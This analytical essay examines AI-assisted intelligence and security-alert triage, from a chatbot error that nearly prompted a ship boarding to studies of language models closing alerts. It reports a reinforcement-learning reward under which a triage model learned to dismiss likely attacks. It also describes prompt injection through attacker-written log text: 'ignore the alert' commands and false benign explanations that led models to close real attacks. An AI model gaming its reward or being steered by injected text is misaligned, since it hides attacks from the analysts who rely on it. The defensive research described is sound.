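The claim came from a chatbot that a special operations analyst had asked about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells the CNN story. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake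 Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce the report, worked out that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. It is unclear from the retellings what prompted this closer look, which could have been a required check or the result of one person's doubts. Either way, officials had a very strong reason to recheck, because they were about to board a Chinese ship. The same false claim might have gone unnoticed in a routine shipping summary.

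The account rests on four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether it posed a threat, so outsiders can check neither the original claim nor the correction. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the manifest intelligence originated has issued a statement, according to Hindustan Times. Three senators have asked for inspector-general investigations, but their letter relies on public reports, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it doesn't confirm the story. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, but didn't say how many.

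If the account is right, people both missed the error and caught it. The analyst was a human in the loop and could presumably have read the manifest intelligence that the chatbot misread.

### Deference to machine advice

Psychologists call this kind of mistake automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to follow wrong advice, as the analyst apparently did, and to overlook problems that the software didn't flag, as some staff may have done before the Minab strike.

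Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured how often people overlook problems. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that announced events needing a response. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. An analyst who examines only flagged items is in a similar position to the aided students.

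Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all the doctors had completed at least 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

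*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to intelligence work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Respondents gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to accept its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the task's difficulty and on how competent respondents were told the adviser was. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some analysts worse at judging its advice, though the survey compared people with different levels of AI knowledge and did not train anyone.

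Military education may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and high-stakes decisions was a reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The survey of the public took place at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and a survey that took a median of 12 minutes can't show how they would behave at the end of a long shift.

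Automation bias persists even when the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. When the software makes fewer errors, reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain, so the final report improves less than the software does.

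People can also trust the software too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling the crew to be sceptical of machines would not have prevented this error.

### Repeated false alarms

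Reviewers who have seen many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be genuine. A student who responds to a quarter of the alarms, and can't tell genuine ones from false ones, misses about three-quarters of the genuine ones.

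This behaviour is partly sensible, because answering an alarm took time from the main task. An analyst whose main task is reading flagged items can't ignore most of them so easily, but can skim them or dismiss them after one line.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used medical records to study how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automated reminders in real work. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who trigger more reminders, may explain some of the decline.

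If the same pattern holds for analysts, reworded copies of old items would take time to read, and the repetition would make analysts less attentive to whatever comes next. Removing near-duplicates before review would then reduce both problems.

There is less evidence from intelligence work itself. According to ExecutiveBiz, Jen Sovada, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer who now works for the security company Claroty, argues that constant alerts lead people and algorithms to focus on the loudest signals and miss "quiet, slow burn anomalies". This is her opinion, and she gave no measurements to support it.

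### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no unreliable machine is involved. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching sooner, often in less time than it normally took to find one.

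Some of these misses came from pressing "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people often noticed the target just after they pressed the key, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An analyst's queue should therefore make it easy to reopen an item just dismissed.

A correction key doesn't solve the whole problem. In later experiments, published as *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they answer "yes", so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were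 rare. An agency could run such sessions with old cases whose answers it knows.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when reading the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a test session differs from a working day in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions.

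This matters during a flood because decoys lower precision, which makes real items rarer among those analysts read. The table below applies the 2005 miss rates to RAND's imagery analyst, who reads 100 images a day, and to the earlier example of a flood of 1,000 decoys. The 23% miss rate is an estimate between the results for one target in ten images and one in a hundred. The flood lowers the share of useful images below any that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2005, so the table uses their highest miss rate for the flood.

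| | Normal day | With 1,000 decoys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images flagged | 206 | 1,176 |
| Share of flagged images that are useful | 3% | 0.5% |
| Useful images opened | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Assumed share missed after opening | 23% | 30% |
| Useful images recognised | 2.3 | 0.37 |

Analysts open 82% fewer useful images and recognise 84% fewer. On these assumptions, nearly all of the loss still comes from images that nobody opens. The real effect on recognition could be larger, because decoys imitate the target and the other objects in the experiment did not. It could also be smaller for written reports, which analysts read for minutes instead of scanning for seconds.

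### Seeing the evidence before the verdict

One remedy for automation bias is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for flaws, summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations of the machine's answer are less dependable because, according to the same summary, they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

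In the ship case, the analyst could have read the manifest intelligence and written down what the cargo appeared to be before asking the chatbot, which would have made any disagreement visible. Failing that, the software could have shown the relevant line of the manifest beside its conclusion so that the analyst could check the claim quickly.

Independent judgment is harder in triage because analysts know the software flagged every item in the queue, even if the screen hides the scores. Mixing in unflagged items would make this less certain, but at a base rate of one in a thousand, nearly all the added items would be useless. Analysts also can't always judge the evidence themselves, because it may be in a language they can't read or run to thousands of intercepts. Reading the original offers little protection if it is forged.

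### A second reader

If two analysts read the same images, each misses 23% of the useful ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only about 5%. But a second reading of the whole queue makes sense only when the team has time left after the first. With capacity for 100 readings a day, the imagery team can read 100 flagged images once or 50 of them twice. On the normal day in the table, reading 100 once finds 2.3 useful images, while reading 50 twice finds 1.4.

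A second reading is a better use of time for the few reports that could lead to action. The main danger in those reports is a false claim, and the second reader's job is to try to refute it. To keep the check independent, the second reader has to go back to the original material and not rely on the first analyst's conclusion. Many people presumably read the ship report as it circulated, but their acceptance added no confirmation if they all read the same text. Two analysts who consult the same chatbot may also make the same mistake.

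Software could help decide which reports need this treatment if every report stated where AI had been used and for what. The ship's report apparently did not make its use of AI obvious, since officials had to discover it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

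### Source ratings and human sources

Many Western agencies rate a report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Keeping the two ratings separate helps readers remember that a source's reliability doesn't determine whether its information is correct. But the ratings apply only to inputs, and a chatbot could draw a false conclusion from an intercept that deserves the highest rating. An agency should therefore record the conclusion as a separate claim and note which person or machine made it.

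In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the March issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI makes human sources more valuable. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at RAND, expects AI to make technical collection cheap and to fill it with noise and disinformation. Case officers can test a human source's reliability over years, and the source can corroborate sensor data. For example, someone who loaded the Chinese ship might have settled what it was carrying, if they had seen the cargo themselves and were not repeating a rumour that had also reached the intercepts.

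Mulligan himself raises the main objection, which is that AI also helps people who invent intelligence for money. A language model given an agent's past reports and the names of colleagues can produce plausible new stories, and image generators can supply the photographs and documents that once required the help of an intelligence service. A good record also protects less well against a double agent, whose handlers can supply true information until they need the agency to believe something false.

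AI might help to expose fabricators. Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even if the model correctly classified 98% of liars and 98% of truth-tellers, half of the agents it flagged would be honest if one agent in fifty was lying. In the article, Mulligan argues for what agencies should do, but makes few claims about current practice and gives no error rates for human sources. Recruiting a source also takes far longer than a commander can wait for an answer about a ship at sea, so using human sources depends on already having the right person in place.

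### Limits on workload

People are especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice when they have a lot to think about. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this finding to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. It suggests giving analysts fewer items and more time for each.

With a lighter workload, some useful items go unread. If RAND's analyst reads 80 images a day instead of 100, they open 2.4 useful ones instead of 3.0. To recognise as many as before, the analyst would have to miss less than 4% of the useful images they open, down from 23%, and none of the evidence above suggests that a slightly lighter workload has so large an effect. An agency could instead keep triage fast and reserve unhurried time for reports that might lead it to send out a boarding party.

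Military users are under pressure to work faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that during the Iran war, the Maven Smart System brought information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. Some of the time saved was probably idle waiting, but some of it gave people a chance to notice mistakes. In the ship case, officials used the time before the boarding to look again. They may have less time to do so before a missile strike.

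## Can a language model be trusted to close alerts?

Agencies could reduce analysts' workload by having a language model read flagged items first and close those that look harmless. A closed item leaves the queue, and usually nobody looks at it again. Most public tests of this idea come from security operations, where the flagged items are alerts about possible attacks on a computer network.

The most detailed test, in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), follows each attack from the first log entry to the analyst's queue. Canale simulated a company network and ran eleven kinds of detection pipeline on it, some with a language model as the last stage. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 internal services, and its 35 logs record about 415,000 events a day. Canale modelled it on what Google has published about its own systems but didn't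 use Google's data.

Canale added 26 types of attack, such as a compromised laptop or an insider copying data. He also added innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. The simulator labels every event, so Canale could count what each pipeline missed.

### Ten false alarms a day

A simple list of known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, which made it unusable. Comparing pipelines on recall alone would have favoured it. Canale therefore ranks each pipeline's alerts by score, goes down the list until it contains ten false alarms per day, and counts the share of attacks found by then. The limit of ten represents the analysts' review capacity.

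| Pipeline, before any language model | Recall if analysts read every alert | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known bad patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Rules with exceptions for normal activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Weak signals combined for each person, device or service | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Weak signals also shared between linked ones | 71% | 19 | 71% |

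Canale found the cut-off using the correct labels, which a real team would not have. To check how much this mattered, he set cut-offs on three simulations and applied them unchanged to seven others. The best pipelines found almost as many attacks as before, but they exceeded ten false alarms a day in up to four of the seven.

### Combining weak signals

The pipelines in the last two rows keep a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device and service. When a suspicious event with weight w arrives, software raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two events with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give a risk of 0.7, which is enough to raise an alert. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens.

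An event weighs less if the rule that detected it fires often. An event with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, but only 0.07 if the rule fires a hundred times. This discount cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30 with no loss of recall. But when 300 harmless new programs appeared on the network each day, the rule for unfamiliar programs lost nearly all its weight, and recall for attacks that used such programs fell from 70% to 5%. An adversary might cause the same loss by setting off a rule many times, though Canale tested only harmless programs.

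Sharing risk between linked entities helps most when an attack leaves traces in several systems. If a stolen laptop behaves oddly, part of the laptop's risk passes to its owner and to the services the owner uses. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed two or more layers of the network, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one layer. The links come from metadata, such as the list of who owns which device. Without that list, one of the pipelines produced 64% more false alarms.

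Growth was a bigger problem. When the number of people and the amount of traffic both grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the better pipelines found fell from 62% to 32%, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. Each event took about as much computing as before, but each attack had to outrank ten times as much innocent activity.

### What the model closed

Canale then gave the alerts to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as the person's role and usual working hours. It returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

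This test simulated two days with 73 attacks. The earlier stages, which combined weak signals but did not share them between linked entities, had detected 39 of the attacks.

| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Attacks with at least one alert left | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |
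| Recall | 53% | 30% | 37% |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from the queue. A manager who tracked only false alarms and precision would have seen a great improvement and missed the lost attacks. Analysts could have found more attacks without the models, 41% of them, by reading the highest-scoring alerts until they reached ten false alarms a day, although that cut-off again relies on hindsight.

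Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. These figures count alerts rather than attacks. Some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, so an analyst could still find them.

Neither model cited an event that was missing from its input, so invented evidence did not cause these losses. Software that checks whether each cited event exists would therefore have passed all of the wrong answers. In real attacks, 56% of the events that flash-lite cited and 68% of those that Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack. The models had relevant evidence and still returned the wrong verdict. Asking again may not help either, since one repeat of the test gave each of the 169 alerts the same verdict as before.

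Better context improved recall. Without the tables describing people and devices, flash-lite's recall fell from 30% to 21%. Letting it search the logs itself raised recall to 47%, but false alarms rose to 18.7 a day.

### Text written by the attacker

An attacker writes some of the text that ends up in a log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) gives as examples the names of stored files and the description a program sends of itself when it connects. A cloud provider records both verbatim. If a pipeline copies the log entry into a language model's input, the attacker can write text that the model reads while deciding whether to report the attack.

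A crude attacker writes a command telling the model to ignore the alert. In Canale's tests, fixed commands like this led flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. A more careful attacker gives the activity an ordinary explanation, which bears directly on the verdict because the model has to decide whether the activity is suspicious or routine.

To test this, Canale had another model write such explanations and try again after seeing only the verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. With the explanations, it closed 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was more resistant. It closed 4 of 28 attacks without added text and 17% of the rest at the first attempt with it, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

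A real attacker would rarely see the model's verdicts. Most attempts also backfired by making the model classify the activity as malicious, so repeated probing could expose the attacker.

Canale's instructions told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That can keep the models from obeying a command hidden in a field, but a false explanation contains no command. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields the provider generates from those an outsider can write. Software should limit the length of the outsider's text, mark it clearly as data, and never use it in raw form to link events. They say their own prototype does not do most of this. Even with these measures, the model would read the false explanation, so a pipeline should also require support from a field the attacker can't write. For instance, a claim of approved maintenance should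 count only if the maintenance schedule confirms it.

Prompt injection means steering a language model through text that it reads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it a risk that no product can fully remove. The NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection* advises designers to rely on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) adds that designers should assume an attacker can override the model's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the guidance also says that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk.

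### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's recommended pipeline follows the same principle. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. A fixed policy also sends analysts every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more, without calling the model. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and may close one only if it returns "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. The earlier stages use tuned rules and share risk between linked entities.

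Over three simulations, this pipeline found 127 of 209 attacks, or 61%, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Of the 127, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on the model, which left at least one alert open for each.

Losing none of 25 attacks is limited evidence, because a model that erased one attack in ten would still lose none of 25 about 7% of the time. When Canale ran the finished pipeline on three fresh simulations, the model erased four of the 128 attacks that the earlier stages had found. The pipeline's recall was 57%, again with 5.8 false alarms a day.

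Canale's summary gives the policy too much credit. When he ran Gemini 4 on every alert from the same linked pipeline without the policy or the confidence rule, it erased only four of the 127 attacks. Most attacks stayed visible because sharing risk between linked entities produces several alerts per attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, and in every case another alert about that attack stayed open. In one simulation, the model left 37% of attacks visible after the simpler pipeline and 67% after the linked one, with the same number of false alarms.

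The extra alerts make more work for analysts, who open about four files for each detected attack. Canale suggests that a real team would merge these files into one incident, but he did not test this. If the model could close the merged incident with one verdict, the extra alerts would no longer protect against missing the attack, unless the policy sent the incident straight to an analyst.

The model also didn't help analysts find more attacks within the budget. On the same three simulations, the earlier stages alone also found about 61% within ten false alarms a day, and on the fresh simulations they found 57%. The model did reduce false alarms, from about ten a day at that cut-off to 5.8. That saves time, but a team that could handle ten might reasonably decide that the time saved isn't worth the risk of missing an attack.

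The attacker who rewrites explanations did worse against the full pipeline, erasing none of the seven attacks it targeted. In two of them it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each of those attacks had another alert that the attacker could not influence. However, an eighth attack disappeared with no added text when Canale ran Gemini 4 on it a second time, so catching an attack in one run does not guarantee catching it in the next.

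The pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) of types added later. The model did not change either figure, because it can only close alerts and the earlier stages had raised no alert for most of the new attacks.

### Confidence and training

The confidence rule depends on the model's self-reported confidence. Canale checked this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would score, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

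A smaller model that Canale trained on labelled alerts always gave a confidence of 0.9, because its training examples all had that value. The rule therefore never stopped it from closing an alert, and in the full pipeline one version erased 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. This failure matters to intelligence work because an agency that can't send secret material to an outside company might well want its own small model.

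More training helped or harmed, depending on the method. After one pass through the labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had never seen. A second pass cut that rate to 13%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the rate to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

The reward may explain the increase. Canale gave 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If the chance of an attack is p, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that learned this rule would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Making the penalty five times larger had mixed results, and Canale treats the explanation as unproven.

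### How far to trust the simulation

The study is a preprint by one author, who was testing a design from his own essay. He has published the code and results, so others can check his arithmetic and repeat the tests, but they can't tell from these files whether a real company's network behaves like the simulated one.

The simulation favours the design. Every system keeps a log, and in most of the tests every record carries the identifiers needed to link it to others. The two-day simulations also contain about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would face. Most alerts in the analysts' queue are therefore about real attacks, which makes the queue look unusually worthwhile. Canale argues that the good results are best cases, while the model caused losses even under these conditions.

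Canale's pipelines did much worse on real data, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had played the attackers. Even with 100 false alarms a day allowed, the pipelines produced only one correct alert. It covered 19 of the 169 attack cases and required a component that the recommended pipeline leaves out. The data came from a single log with no table of who owned what, so there was little to link. An intelligence agency that collects from many unrelated sources may often have the same problem.

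### Other tests of language-model triage

An independent study found losses of a similar size. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and asked GPT-4.1 to assess 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding. It dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising its reasoning it used. The comparable figures in Canale's study are 36% for Gemini 4 and 53% for flash-lite. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

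A likely reason, they found, is that the model usually closed an alert when its searches returned no records, even though it may only have searched for the wrong thing. In those cases, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

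Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires more evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. One model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was innocent, or if the search was thorough enough. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were about the attack.

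The debate between models may matter less than the instructions for searching. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first model alone missed 7.4% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one.

The sample was also narrow. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms, so a filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed fewer attack alerts than the full system. Nobody could have known that in advance, and on another network most failed web requests would be harmless. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, so an analyst could have discovered the campaign from any one of them.

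Two other studies were more favourable. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents, but it escalated 27% of the false alarms, compared with about 10% for Canale's models. It may therefore have missed fewer attacks partly because it was set more cautiously, rather than because its judgement was better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 real alerts in a set of 100 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 false ones. If only one alert in a thousand were real, rather than half, the same 8% false-positive rate would produce about 80 false alarms for every real alert.

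There is little evidence from intelligence material itself. OSINT Combine, a company that sells training and software for open-source intelligence, gave two chatbots the same written criteria and about 100 posts about the European Union. ChatGPT rated 32% of the posts as high or critical priority and Claude rated 25%. Nobody had established the correct ratings, so the test doesn't show which was better. At 10,000 posts a day, the same gap would give analysts 700 more posts to read each day if their agency used ChatGPT instead of Claude.

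## What can transparent filters stop?

Canale's recommended pipeline put a fixed policy in front of the language model, so the most serious alerts reached analysts whatever the model's verdict. The policy is a transparent filter, meaning that people can read its rule and it records a reason for every decision. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the policy will do with a given alert.

Suppose the channel that carried the launcher photograph has a rule to hold every item after the fifth that one account sends in a day. When the rule holds a photograph, software records the rule's version, the account and the times of the five earlier items. An analyst who disputes the decision can then tell whether the fault lies in the rule or in the data, as when software has merged two people's accounts. The rule also needs a named owner with the authority to change it. Otherwise a rule written for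 one crisis may still be holding items years later.

The filter should quarantine blocked items instead of deleting them. If the agency later learns that a blocked account belongs to a railway worker, it can release everything the worker sent. An adversary can fill the quarantine too. At 900 decoys a day, a 30-day quarantine would hold 27,000 items, which are cheap to store, but nobody will read them one by one. Staff therefore need to be able to release items in groups, such as all those from one account. Someone still has to notice that an item was blocked by mistake, which is one reason to audit blocked items.

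### Explanations for opaque classifiers

Many classifiers are too complicated to read, so developers often add software that explains each decision afterwards, for example by listing the words that most affected the score or by asking a language model to write a justification. These explanations are estimates of how the classifier reached its decision. They can be wrong, and they can look convincing even when the decision is wrong. In Canale's tests, the models cited real log entries to support mistaken verdicts. By contrast, the reason a quota records is the whole cause of its decision.

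The main argument for opaque classifiers is that they are often more accurate. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) compared detectors of malicious Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. A linear classifier, with one readable weight per feature, had an F1 of 0.305, while the best opaque one reached 0.481. Part of the gap arose because the opaque model could use features that first appeared after training, but an opaque model limited to the linear model's fixed list of 10,000 features still reached 0.457. Software can itemise any one of the linear model's decisions, but 10,000 weights are too many for a person to understand the model as a whole.

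An explanation that lists influential words can help an attacker as well as an analyst, because the attacker can build decoys around those words. To make their decoys, Shafee and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate which three words in each security tweet mattered most, then told GPT-4o to keep those words and change others around them.

An agency could use both opaque and transparent filters. It could let an opaque model rank items, where a mistake only moves an item to the wrong place in the queue, and require a readable rule for any decision that removes an item from view. Some items would still rank so low that nobody reaches them.

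### Quotas on sources

Suppose the images in RAND's example come from public accounts, 20 of which send the 1,000 decoys. Without a quota, the analyst finds 0.53 useful images a day. If each account can add only five images a day, 100 decoys get in and System 1 flags 97 of them. The flagged pile shrinks from 1,176 images to 303, and the analyst finds about 2.0 useful images a day, assuming the quota blocks none of them.

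| Accounts sending decoys | Decoys admitted at five per account | Useful images found by reading 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 62 | 310 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.53 |

The second row uses the number of accounts that Clemson University researchers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. With 200 accounts, each sends exactly five decoys, so the quota blocks none of them. But the adversary has to open or steal 180 more accounts, which may be easy on a messaging platform and much harder where each source has to prove its identity.

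The assumption that quotas block nothing useful is optimistic. Under a quota of five, a witness who posts 30 photographs of a passing train would lose 25, any of which might show the launcher. News agencies send hundreds of items a day, so an intelligence agency will probably give established sources a higher limit. That favours old accounts over new ones, including old accounts that an adversary has hijacked. Shafee and colleagues also note that lists of trusted sources are hard to keep up to date and that the sources on them can become less accurate.

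A stricter option is to make all new accounts share one quota, so that opening more of them gains nothing. Suppose new accounts share 100 places a day and genuine newcomers send 50 items. If an adversary adds 1,000 decoys, only about five of the genuine items get in. The shared quota protects the analyst's time, but it also gives the adversary an easy way to keep out reports from new witnesses.

Quarantine is a better compromise. If an analyst finds one of the witness's first five photographs useful, software can release the other 25 at once. It would release a decoy account's remaining decoys only if one of the first five convinced the analyst.

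### Near-copies

A quota is easier to apply fairly if software first groups copies of the same item, so that one photograph posted five times doesn't use up an account's limit. Finding exact copies is simple, but editing a single character defeats an exact match. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text before a language model reads it, reports a duplicate rate among 13,197 real chatbot prompts of 5.8% with exact matching and 31.3% with MinHash, a standard method for finding near-copies.

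MinHash first cuts each text into short overlapping pieces called shingles. The similarity of two texts, s, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both texts combined. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, because 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs. Software therefore uses a hash function to turn each shingle into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every distinct shingle in the two texts is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two texts' smallest numbers match only if they share that shingle, so the probability of a match equals s.

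Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. Software divides the signature into 20 bands of five and compares two texts only if all five numbers match in at least one band. A given band matches with probability s⁵, so, as *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives for the general case, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

This probability is 0.9996 for a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.047 for a pair with a similarity of 0.3, so most unrelated pairs never need a full comparison. Engineers can move the cut-off by changing the bands. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight numbers to clean text for training language models. By the same formula, that would catch 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and fewer than one in a thousand with a similarity of 0.3.

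Short texts are difficult to match. If "passed" is replaced with "left" in the caption "a missile launcher passed the station last night", the two versions share three of nine three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.33, and the 20 bands catch the pair only 8% of the time. With five-character shingles, the similarity is 0.65 and the chance rises to about 92%. But a paraphrase such as "rocket truck seen going by the railway stop overnight" shares almost no shingles with the original, whatever the shingle length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that paraphrases and translations can escape MinHash because the method doesn't assess meaning. Most of the Lisbon study's paraphrases would probably escape too, although nobody tested them.

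Software can filter photographs with robust hashing, which gives similar images the same or a similar fingerprint. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that the fingerprint should survive resizing and recompression, which would change an ordinary hash. This is useful against a flood of reposted war footage. Robust hashing should still keep apart two photographs of the same train taken from opposite platforms, which matters because they may come from two witnesses.

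### Grouping by meaning

Software can catch paraphrases by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the software groups texts whose embeddings are close. This can match "rocket truck" with "missile launcher", and a text with its translation if the model handles both languages.

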